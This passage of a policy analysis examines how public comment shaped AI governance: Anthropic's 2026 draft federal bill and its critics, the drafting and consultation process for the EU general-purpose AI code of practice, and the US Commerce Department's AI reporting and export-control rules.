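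Fan and Yao also compared organisations with individuals. They sorted changes to the heavily discussed obligations into changes of wording and changes in what a company would have to do. The program was poor at telling these apart, putting 58 obligations in the wording category when human readers put only 15 there. By the human count, organisations made up most of the commenters on 13 of the 15 wording changes, but on only 57 of the 100 substantive changes.

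This result doesn't show that individuals are more influential. The public portal had removed organisations' names, so Fan and Yao had to guess from each comment's title who had sent it. Under a stricter method, organisations were in the majority on only 4 of 111 obligations, too few for a comparison. Comparisons within the same rule were also inconclusive. The organisations include charities and universities as well as companies, so the result doesn't test the Yackees' finding about business.

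Fan and Yao conclude that the main inequality arises before an agency reads any comments. To have an effect, a commenter must notice which obligation matters, understand its consequences and ask for a specific change before the deadline. Their figures are too weak to establish this conclusion, but it is plausible, and withheld evidence would make the problem worse. Suppose a proposed rule let developers skip a report whenever their tests found no danger. A commenter who didn't know that certain tests often miss dangerous capabilities might overlook this exemption and spend a whole comment on the reporting deadline.

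### What three governments did with comments on AI

*Lost in Translation* is closer to the subject of AI but uses a simpler method. It compares what each government published before and after its consultation, then rates the government on a scale from informing the public to letting the public decide.

In the United States, the official in charge said in a speech that his agency had "listened to concerns", but did not describe them. The agency's report on open models mentioned the consultation but did not explain how comments had affected the report.

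Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the deadline. The roadmap had the same structure and content as the draft and marked no changes as coming from the public. The ministry told the researchers that its technical team had analysed the comments and included relevant contributions. With only 73 responses, that is possible, but nobody outside the ministry can tell which ones it used.

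The Australian government took more than five months to publish an interim response, which summarised the comments and linked people's concerns to planned measures. The government responded to suggestions from the software company Salesforce, an insurance association and an anonymous individual, among others. It also linked the public's requests for specialist oversight to a temporary expert group, which advised the government until September 2024.

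*Lost in Translation* gives the United States, Colombia and Australia the same rating, finding that each government informed people, consulted them and acknowledged their comments, but was not "responsive". This seems harsh on Australia, which named the submissions it was answering and set up a body that commenters had asked for. The method can show whether a government explained its use of comments, but not whether the comments changed officials' minds, because a government may be persuaded without admitting it, or may credit the public with something it had already planned. The evidence therefore does not establish the subtitle's claim that "Policymakers are not really listening" for the United States and Colombia. It supports the narrower complaint that commenters there could not find out whether their comments had made any difference.

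### Influence outside the docket

Many of the most active commenters also try to influence policy through other channels. Tran and colleagues note that the AI industry has an enormous advantage over other groups in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. A business that cites little in its docket comments may have made its main argument elsewhere.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, has tried to stop states from regulating AI separately. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the association's campaign against a broad AI law in Connecticut. The association opposed the bill at a committee hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May, but he signed it. The association had also published an estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government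 about $600 billion through 2035. Most of this came from extra tax revenue, because the association assumed that companies would adopt AI faster. An agency that relied on the estimate for a rule would have to answer serious criticism of it, but legislators can quote the number without doing so.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission invited comment on a proposed statement that federal law displaces conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's director had made a similar argument about the president's powers in a December 2025 article. Neither argument required knowledge of what frontier models can do, so officials' better information about the models is no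 reason to discount them.

These groups mainly criticised other people's proposals. An organisation has more control if it writes the proposal itself. Officials invited outsiders to help shape a text in the EU's drafting groups, whereas Anthropic wrote its own proposal and took it privately to legislators in Washington.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic published its "Advanced AI Framework", a set of ideas for federal law, in June 2026 and then turned it into a draft bill. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said policymakers had wanted to see what the framework would look like as legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as saying the company shared the draft with "a small number of congressional offices". Politico published the draft on 16 October.

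Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in harm or of killing or badly hurting more than 50 people. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for an order blocking the model, and no other federal body could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would register with Commerce, examine developers and their models, and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

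The draft would also override some state laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It competed with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July after sharing a discussion draft in June.

Nothing required Anthropic to show its draft to the public, since the duty to take comments applies to agencies making rules, not to Congress or to companies proposing laws. But the choice of readers mattered, because a legislator's staff could read a detailed text from a company that knows a great deal about frontier models, while the groups most likely to find the text's weaknesses had not seen it. For example, whether $1 billion is a sensible threshold depends partly on how models might cause smaller but still serious harm, and Anthropic knows more about that than most congressional offices do.

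Once the text was public, critics found specific problems within days. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) collected several of them. The draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Judges would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noticed that the draft did not require them to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Both critics could find these problems by reading the text, without access to a model or a secret test.

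Hashim also objects that the draft would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Without that power, the department could not hold a comment period on such standards. If the arrangements worked badly, outsiders would have to persuade Congress to pass another law. They could not ask a state legislature for stronger rules on the same subjects, because the state laws would also be overridden.

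Anthropic had some reason to want limits on officials' discretion. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A broad power to set standards could let a hostile official punish one company. But public comment, written reasons and court review also protect companies from such officials, without preventing an agency from updating its rules.

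Some critics also saw some merit in the draft. Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, though he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim thought it improved on that bill in its provisions on company security, models that escape control and the use of AI to automate AI research.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 20 October Anthropic had told legislators it would rewrite part of the draft. Cimino said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". This is unusually direct evidence that criticism had an effect, since the company responded within days and said what it would change. However, the criticism changed only what Anthropic was asking for, and the draft had no legal force.

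A larger change followed on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a new proposal. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, says he now wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. He also proposed compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties. Both points address critics' objections to the October draft.

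The critics may have persuaded him, but the political situation had also changed. On 19 November, Trahan had announced that the FRONTIER Act would let stronger state laws survive, and Democrats were due to take control of the House in January. A company that wanted to influence the leading bill had good reason to move toward that position, whatever it thought of the criticism. By 29 November, Trahan had published only a section-by-section summary of her changes, so state officials could not yet check who would decide whether a state law was "more protective" than the federal one.

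## How did the EU consult on its code for general-purpose AI?

The EU's AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to write the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Nearly 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts, and the experts also met developers separately.

The AI Office could not yet compel developers to hand over information, and it had few ways of checking what they told it. The developers who commented therefore knew more about frontier models than the people writing the rules. A government with unpublished test results, by contrast, knows more than most of its commenters.

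### From the first consultation to the final text

On 30 July 2024 the AI Office invited people to apply to join the drafting process. At about the same time it opened a written consultation, which drew 427 submissions before it closed in September. Applications closed on 25 August, and nearly 1,000 people attended the first online plenary on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024).

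The plenary had four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how developers should assess systemic risk, reduce it by technical means and manage it within their companies. The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs from experts who had applied. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, chaired the group on technical measures. Only the chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text.

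| Stage | Who could see the text | Who could comment | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation, July to September 2024 | No draft yet | Stakeholders generally | The AI Office set the questions |
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Everyone | Participants and observers until 28 November, and developers in workshops | Chairs and vice-chairs |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Everyone | Participants and observers until 15 January, and developers in workshops | Chairs and vice-chairs |
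| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Everyone | Participants and observers until 30 March, developers in workshops, and civil society in one late workshop | Chairs and vice-chairs |
| Last revision, April to July 2025 | The drafters, the AI Office and reportedly some developers | Developers, in further consultations | Chairs and vice-chairs |
| Final text, 10 July 2025 | Everyone | No further comment round | The Commission and member states judged whether it was adequate, and companies chose whether to sign |

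Participants sent 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). These numbers are high given that only about 400 organisations had places and each could send one response, although academics and other experts could also respond as individuals.

The drafters published the second draft three weeks after comments closed on the first, so they had little time to use the responses. In the introduction to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they warned that a passage might be unchanged only because they had not got to it yet. Commenters therefore could not tell from an unchanged passage whether the drafters had rejected their suggestions.

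The final text was due by 2 May 2025 but appeared on 10 July, according to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). MediaLaws reports that consultations with developers took place during the delay. Other participants had no further round of written comment after 30 March, so they had the least access when the wording was closest to final.

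### How participants could comment

In a survey on the first draft of its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the EU AI Office asked participants to rate each measure using four options, ranging from removing it entirely to "close to where it needs to be". Participants could then explain the rating and suggest improvements. They had up to 2,000 characters for each answer on transparency and copyright, but only 500, or about 80 words, for each answer on systemic risk.

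The length limits reduced the reading burden that Wagner described in American rulemaking, but they were tightest on some of the most technical questions. Participants could also upload supporting documents, which helped organisations with enough staff to write them.

The AI Office kept the responses confidential, though some participants published their own. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) contains the company's comments on the systemic risks in the first draft, and the ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee, which represents computing professionals, responded publicly to the second. Participants often didn't know what they needed to rebut, whereas a university can read a developer's comment in an American docket and respond to it. Researchers also can't match comments to changes clause by clause, as Fan and Yao did with EPA rules.

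The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) reports that participants in the meetings could give verbal feedback, question the chairs and answer live polls. But MediaLaws, a critic of the Commission, reports that each working group had about 300 members and that only ten preselected people could speak at each meeting.

*Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, describes the meetings as most participants experienced them. Participants submitted questions in advance through an online platform and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. They could not unmute themselves and could react to speakers only with emojis. The accounts are compatible, since ten people could speak while hundreds watched.

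Participants also found it hard to organise. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

Developers could attend the same meetings, but they also had workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs. The first was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft, while the drafters were still writing it. The Commission promised in December to share the workshop minutes with all plenary participants, but sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that participants had not received them. Without the minutes, other participants could not check what developers had claimed.

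### Why the drafters relied on developers

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, three weeks after the final code appeared, and the Commission could not enforce them for another year. So the drafters had to rely on public research, their own expertise and whatever developers chose to tell them.

The AI Office's survey asked developers which kinds of technical information they already produced internally, which would cost them most to provide, and which they would prefer the code not to encourage them to publish. Only developers could answer these questions reliably, but they had a reason to overstate their costs and little to deter them. They faced no fine for a misleading answer, and confidentiality prevented rivals and academics from challenging what they said.

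The drafters were open about how much they did not know. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) asked participants how to define levels of severity, whether a standard was already emerging, and how to judge whether an evaluation had been thorough enough. Experts like Bengio could recognise an implausible answer, but their expertise did not give them access to a company's unpublished tests.

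Under the second draft, each developer would set and justify its own risk tiers, including one at which it would consider a risk unacceptable. Developers would also estimate when their models might reach higher tiers. This was a reasonable way to write rules without knowing where the thresholds should be, but it gave the companies the first say on a central question. The draft also required them to follow any guidance on tiers that the AI Office later issued, so officials could take back some of that control once they knew more.

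The drafters also tried to close the information gap through the code itself. Under the second and third drafts, developers would report to the AI Office on each model with systemic risk, giving the results of their risk assessments and their reasons for releasing it.

One change to these reports shows how the drafters depended on information they couldn't check. The first draft would have required a developer's report to match what the company used internally to decide whether to develop or release a model. Some respondents said this would be onerous and could harm internal decision-making. For example, company lawyers might insist on approving any research into systemic risks before staff began it. The drafters removed the requirement and asked for the reasoning behind the decision instead.

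This is strong evidence that comments affected the code, because the drafters described the objection and explained their response, though they did not identify who raised it. If the warning was accurate, the drafters avoided a rule that would have discouraged safety research, but if it was exaggerated, companies escaped a duty to show officials the material that had informed their decisions. To find out which was true, the AI Office would have needed to know how developers' legal departments behaved.

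### Discrimination and the list of systemic risks

The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The drafters asked which other risks to add. They also asked how to treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

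The second draft kept discrimination on the main list but specified that this did not include lawful expression or deliberate misuse. It mentioned automated research under loss of human oversight. It also added a second list, "additional risks for consideration", which included privacy violations, major accidents, abuse images and harm to the environment.

Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, objected that developers could treat the second list as optional. She was right that it was weaker than the main list, but the drafters had slightly strengthened the wording on risks such as privacy violations and major accidents. The first draft said only that developers "may" identify such risks, whereas the second draft committed developers to considering them. This still disappointed people who wanted those risks on the main list.

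The third draft moved discrimination to a list of risks for "potential consideration", according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Developers would have to examine it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to a model's high-impact capabilities. Google and Microsoft had asked, in identical wording, for assessment of discrimination risks to become optional in lobby papers sent to EU member states. Civil society groups protested in an open letter that measures against fundamental rights abuses should not be voluntary, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern". The final code's list of specified risks does not include discrimination either.

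The drafters made the change the two companies wanted, and the identical wording is good evidence that the companies coordinated their lobbying. It doesn't prove that the lobbying caused the change, because the papers went to governments and the drafters may have heard the same argument in a workshop or from a member state.

The drafters may also have had a legal reason, because the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and much less capable models can discriminate too. But Recital 110, an explanatory passage on systemic risk, mentions harmful bias and discrimination. A drafter could reasonably have decided either way on whether discrimination is a systemic risk without hearing from Google or Microsoft.

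Politics is another possible explanation. In February 2025, after comments closed on the second draft and before the third appeared, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". Meta and Google had criticised the code a week earlier. The European Parliament's research service describes a wider shift in EU policy towards simpler rules and competitiveness after the AI Act's adoption (EPRS, 2025). The workshop minutes and the 336 responses to the second draft might help distinguish between these explanations, but the public can't read them.

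### External assessment

Under the first draft, qualified third parties would validate developers' key results, especially for the most severe risks. Developers would also let outsiders, including academics and civil society groups, carry out open-ended testing. Under the second draft, developers would include outside assessors' reports in their own reports to the AI Office and explain whether and how the assessments had affected the decision to release a model.

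Under the third draft, a developer would obtain an independent external assessment before putting a model with systemic risk on the market, "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". After release, the developer would help outsiders carry out exploratory assessments.

Soon after the first draft appeared, the lawyers Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess complained in an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2024) that the initial consultation had raised third-party audits, which they thought went beyond the code's purpose. A nonprofit employee told Corporate Europe Observatory that the technology industry also resisted external evaluation during the drafting.

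The drafters kept external assessment in all three drafts, and the final code still provides for outside evaluators, which suggests that developers did not get everything they wanted. The drafters may have kept the requirement because commenters asked for it or because they themselves already supported it. However, the code makes an exception for models that are safe enough, and the developer will usually have the most evidence about whether its model qualifies.

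### Copyright and performance indicators

Developers gained more on copyright. The first draft would have required them to publish adequate information about how they respected rights reservations, which are notices that forbid the use of a work for training. The third draft only "encouraged" them to publish a summary of their copyright policy, though they would also take reasonable measures to let affected rightsholders obtain information about their web crawlers.

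Corporate Europe Observatory found a similar change for datasets that developers obtained from others. Earlier wording required "copyright due diligence", but the third draft required only reasonable efforts to find out how the data had been collected. Google and Microsoft had argued that the stricter copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. Writers, by contrast, wanted a list of every copyrighted title used in training, because an author who doesn't know whether a company used her book can't easily complain.

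The chairs of the copyright section said that they had kept the core of the earlier drafts in a "simplified and clearer form". That is accurate for some measures, such as developers' commitment not to bypass paywalls. But a duty to make reasonable efforts is weaker, as well as simpler, than a duty to carry out due diligence. Several measures changed in the direction developers had requested, which makes it more plausible that developers influenced the changes than if only one measure had.

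The drafters also dropped the code's performance indicators, after asking participants in the first survey which one they would add for each measure. The second draft contained several indicators, such as the percentage of identified risks for which a developer had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. The third draft had none, because the drafters chose to strengthen the reporting commitments instead. Participants who had written indicators under a two-week deadline could reasonably feel that they had wasted their time.

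### Did developers have privileged access?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that developers had "structural advantages". Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list for the developer workshops. The roughly 350 organisations not on the list could not attend. Civil society groups often had only one or two people to follow the whole process.

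Civil society got one workshop, after the third draft. Van der Geest said participants learned there that only minor changes were still possible. MediaLaws reports that civil society had no workshop, but the account from a named participant is more specific and probably more reliable.

European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the criticism, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had been able to take part through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which says that developers had dedicated workshops in addition to the plenary because the code was mainly addressed to them.

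That is a better defence than Regnier's. Developers would have to carry out the measures, and they had information the drafters needed. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because it gave developers direct access but also included civil society, which the Act did not require. But the drafters could have met developers separately and still shared the minutes, or held a civil society workshop while major changes were still possible.

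*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) makes the more serious allegation that, in the final months, a few leading American companies received bilateral meetings and "exclusive access" to the latest version of the text. The claim carries some weight because Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, but it appeared in an opinion article without supporting documents. If it is true, those companies could argue over wording that nobody else outside the process had seen.

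Critics also objected to the consultants the AI Office hired to support the process. The two campaign groups prepared a complaint for the European Ombudsman alleging that two of the consultants, Wavestone and Intellera, had commercial ties to developers. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that Wavestone helped French companies adopt a Microsoft AI product and that Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sold AI services. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaign groups that such ties did not automatically create a conflict of interest, although they could be politically problematic.

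Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Padova and Thess, who wanted a larger role for developers, had also warned against letting consultants screen participants' input and draw conclusions from it. Whoever had sent a comment, a bad summary could lose its main point before a drafter saw it.

### The opposite complaint

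Many developers thought the process gave them too little influence. Padova and Thess calculated that developers made up only about 4% of the participants, although the Act gives them a more direct role than other groups. They also thought the chairs were too academic. In January 2025, Google told the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed developers.

The number of participants is a poor measure of influence because participants didn't vote on the text. A company with few representatives in the plenary but regular meetings with the drafters may have more influence than a large group that mostly answers polls.

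Developers had a stronger argument against the draft's content. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and a lobby paper in the German parliament's register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, warned of overly prescriptive and unnecessary rules. The code was supposed to explain how companies could meet their duties under the Act, so the drafters needed a good reason for anything that looked like a new duty. Outsiders could assess this objection by comparing the draft with the Act, without needing secret information.

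Developers could also refuse to sign. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google expressed doubts. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without these companies. Meta and Google had still not decided the day after the code was published, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players* (2025). By August, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the signatories, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* (2025).

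Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission worried too much about getting developers to sign the code, because it could approve the code for general use without their signatures. But as long as officials judged success by signatures, developers had leverage that did not depend on what they knew. A better-informed AI Office would have had less need to accept developers' claims about costs or testing, but it would still have wanted them to sign.

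The drafters defended the process in their introductions to the drafts, saying that they were independent and had no financial interests, that participants' feedback had led to "substantial changes", and that they were trying to be as transparent as possible. In an outside assessment, *Next Steps in Addressing Systemic AI Risk*, Küsters (2025) thought the second draft was a significant improvement that addressed important feedback, although he saw procedural obstacles to wider participation.

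When the final code appeared, Virkkunen described it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Most of these stakeholders could comment on the code but had no part in writing it, so "co-designed" overstates their role. In its formal assessment of 1 August 2025, the Commission found that the code took due account of the needs of affected parties. MediaLaws objects that the assessment largely avoided the complaints about procedure.

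### Consultations since the drafts

The AI Office also consulted on other documents for general-purpose models while the experts were writing the code. One was the template for the summaries of training data that developers must publish. The office presented preliminary ideas for the template to the code's participants and took their comments until 31 January 2025. In spring 2025 the Commission consulted on guidelines for general-purpose models. The code's drafters expected official guidance to clarify which companies the rules covered, including those that modify someone else's model.

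Officials held both consultations before they could demand information from developers, so they faced the same disadvantage as the drafters. The 2026 draft regulation on enforcement proceedings, on which the Future of Life Institute commented, came closer to the date those powers began. But it covered how the AI Office should conduct cases, so evidence about what models could do mattered little for most of it.

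Outsiders can also challenge the code after its adoption. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code allowed exemptions from the Act's requirement to keep information on energy use up to date. The complaint depended on comparing two public texts. On 19 February 2026 the European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry into possible discrepancies between the code and the Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026). The Ombudswoman can recommend changes but can't order them.

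The AI Office also meets signatories in a taskforce. In July 2026, at its fourth meeting, the taskforce discussed how information about how models behave in real use could help developers monitor them and assess systemic risks, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The AI Office can therefore discuss new evidence with the companies that signed the code before it consults anyone else.

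It is not yet clear whether the AI Office has used information from developers in a public consultation. It sent its first formal requests under the AI Act only in August 2026, so it has had little time to do so. The next revision of the code will be a better test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the AI Office will review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by summer 2027. Signatories will receive any updated text and an invitation to sign it. By the time of the review, the AI Office may have model reports from several developers. It could then tell other commenters, for example, how many companies had used the exception from external assessment, without naming any of them.

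## What did comment do to the US Commerce Department's AI rules?

Public comment had little visible effect on three AI rules that BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, proposed or issued between 2024 and 2026. A change of president explains what happened to the 2024 and January 2025 rules better than the comments do. BIS is taking comments on the November 2026 rule until 19 January 2027.

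| Rule | When BIS took comments | When companies had to comply | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs (proposed September 2024) | Before adopting a rule | Never | Apparently abandoned |
| Spread of AI chips and model weights (January 2025) | After issuing the rule | Mostly from 15 May 2025, but BIS never enforced it | Rescinded |
| Remote access to AI chips (November 2026) | After issuing the rule | From 19 November 2026, with some grace periods | In force |

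### A proposal to report large training runs

In September 2024, BIS proposed that American companies report their largest AI projects every three months. Mayer Brown's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Proposal To Require Reporting* (2024) describes two thresholds. A company would have to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations that it was conducting or planned to start within six months. It would also have to report acquiring or building a computing cluster with fast enough connections between its machines and a theoretical maximum speed of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations would take about 12 days, though real training runs are slower. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

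After a company reported, BIS would send it questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS could ask for the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and about the measures protecting the model's weights from theft. It could also ask about subjects that the proposal didn't list. The penalties for failing to comply included a fine and up to a year in prison.

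BIS particularly wanted comments on how often companies should report, how it should collect and store their data, and where it should set the technical thresholds. People had until 11 October to respond, 32 days after BIS released the proposal.

Officials already had information that most commenters lacked. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) reports that BIS sent selected AI companies a one-off survey in January 2024, asking for much the same information as the September proposal. The survey was compulsory. Also in January, the White House announced that companies were reporting their safety test results, but the law firm Mayer Brown could connect this announcement to the survey only after reading the proposal.

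The survey probably helped BIS most with the thresholds. BIS believed that "all or virtually all models in use" had required fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold mattered mainly for future models. A university researcher could use published trends to argue that it was too high or too low, but couldn't count the companies about to cross it. Outsiders were better placed to answer the question about storage, since a computer security specialist could tell BIS how to protect the reports without having read one.

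### What the commenters wanted

Bullock describes comments from two developers and a libertarian advocacy group. Anthropic asked BIS to require reports every six months instead of every three, give companies longer to answer questions, and adjust some definitions. It also wanted BIS to handle sensitive answers securely.

Less frequent reports would have left BIS less well informed. Suppose reports were due in January and July, and a company decided in February to start a large training run in April. BIS would hear about the run in July, three months after it began. With quarterly reports, BIS would hear in April. To decide whether earlier notice justified the extra paperwork, officials needed to know how far ahead developers plan and how many hours a report takes to write. Anthropic could supply those facts, but it would also save work if BIS agreed to less frequent reports.

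OpenAI asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure and verify that safe, reliable and effective AI remained available. BIS had the broader purpose of giving the government accurate, current information for policy decisions. Mayer Brown expected the reports to inform later regulation. If BIS had accepted OpenAI's limit on use, officials might have had trouble using the reports to justify a stricter rule.

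The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected to the proposal's legal basis. BIS relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The foundation argued that the Act was an emergency law and that the government should not use it in ordinary times for purposes unconnected with defence manufacturing.

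Past practice gave the legal objection some support. Governments had mainly used section 705 for one-off surveys of defence industries (including one of the AI industry in 1994), whereas BIS now wanted regular reports with no end date. But Bullock thought the objection was weak, because the Act defines national defence broadly and doesn't say that surveys must end. People could take part in this dispute without seeing any test results.

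The comments showed BIS that none of the leading developers that responded opposed compulsory reporting in principle, something it could not have learned by testing a model. Bullock concluded that these developers were unlikely to sue, which mattered because a legal challenge would probably have to come from a company subject to the rule. Their comments weren't binding promises, but they had also agreed to share similar information voluntarily, which makes their acceptance more believable.

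### The end of the reporting proposal

In October 2024, Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version of the rule soon unless the next administration changed course. Donald Trump won the presidential election the following month, and in January 2025 he revoked Executive Order 14110, in which President Biden had told the Commerce Department to require these reports. BIS appears never to have adopted the rule.

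Revoking the order removed the instruction to collect reports, but it did not repeal the Defense Production Act. The new administration could have continued with the proposal if it had wanted the information.

The comments are a poor explanation for BIS's decision not to finalize the rule, because BIS could have met most of the developers' requests by amending it. The foundation got the outcome it wanted, but prominent Republicans had been making the same legal criticism since the months after Biden signed the order in October 2023. A researcher who compared the comments with the result might credit the foundation with a success that was probably due to the election.

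### The January 2025 rule on chips and model weights

BIS announced its next major AI rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. It was meant to control how advanced AI spread around the world. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule created a worldwide licence requirement for exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers do not release the weights publicly).

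Exporters could send chips to 18 allies and partners without applying for a licence each time. BIS would normally approve applications for many other countries until each country reached a cap, and would normally refuse applications for the most sensitive destinations.

BIS issued this as an interim final rule, and the exemption for export controls meant it did not have to show an emergency. The outgoing administration also had a practical reason to skip prior comment, since even a 30-day comment period would have ended after Trump took office.

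People had about four months to comment, until 15 May, which was longer than in 2024. But companies had to start complying with most of the changes that same day, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). A company that objected to the rule would still have had to spend those four months preparing to obey it. In 2024, developers could object to the reporting proposal before they had any duty to prepare for.

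Industry and American allies protested about the rule's impact, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The allies' reaction is easy to understand, because the list of 18 favoured countries included only ten of the European Union's 27 members and left out Poland, which is also a NATO ally. Foreign governments and chip companies knew more than BIS did about what they stood to lose, and they could tell American officials about it without needing classified information.

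In May 2025, the month comments were due, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. That left officials little or no time to study comments filed near the deadline. They may already have heard the main objections, because large companies and foreign governments can contact them directly.

The change of administration was probably the main reason the rule was dropped. Trump's appointees had not chosen the policy, so they could drop it without admitting a mistake. But they didn't oppose chip controls in general, and they took four months to announce the decision, so the protests may help explain why they dropped this rule while keeping others.

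### A slow replacement

BIS took much longer to replace the Diffusion Rule than to abandon it. In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, it planned to rescind parts of the rule and create a "more streamlined framework" for exporting American AI. On 26 February 2026, the White House office that reviews regulations received a final rule from BIS called "AI Action Plan Implementation", according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The entry continued the Diffusion Rule under a new title.

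BIS did not formally rescind the Diffusion Rule until November 2026, so the February draft had not completed the rescission. BIS used another interim final rule and asked the public for new comments. A final rule would have been the natural place to answer the comments it had invited in 2025.

During the intervening 18 months, companies could not be sure which parts of the Diffusion Rule still applied, because some parts had repeated earlier BIS guidance, according to Morrison Foerster. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) criticises BIS for discarding the rule before it had a replacement. During this period, Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips could apparently still rent time on them in other countries.

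The formal rescission removed the control on model weights, the part of the Diffusion Rule that applied most directly to frontier AI. BIS kept other parts, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing. It is unclear whether any comment persuaded officials to keep or remove these provisions.

### When comments did change export controls

Comments have had a clearer effect when the officials who wrote a rule stayed in office to revise it. BIS revised its October 2022 controls on chip exports to China a year later, under the same administration, and built on the comments, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). BIS clarified some licence exemptions and explained which activities by Americans it prohibited.

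The revised controls were also stricter. BIS had previously judged a chip partly by how fast it could exchange data with other chips. It replaced that test with one based on performance density, which is roughly a chip's computing power relative to its size. It also restricted more chips and manufacturing equipment. Commenters helped make the policy clearer but did not persuade BIS to retreat from it.

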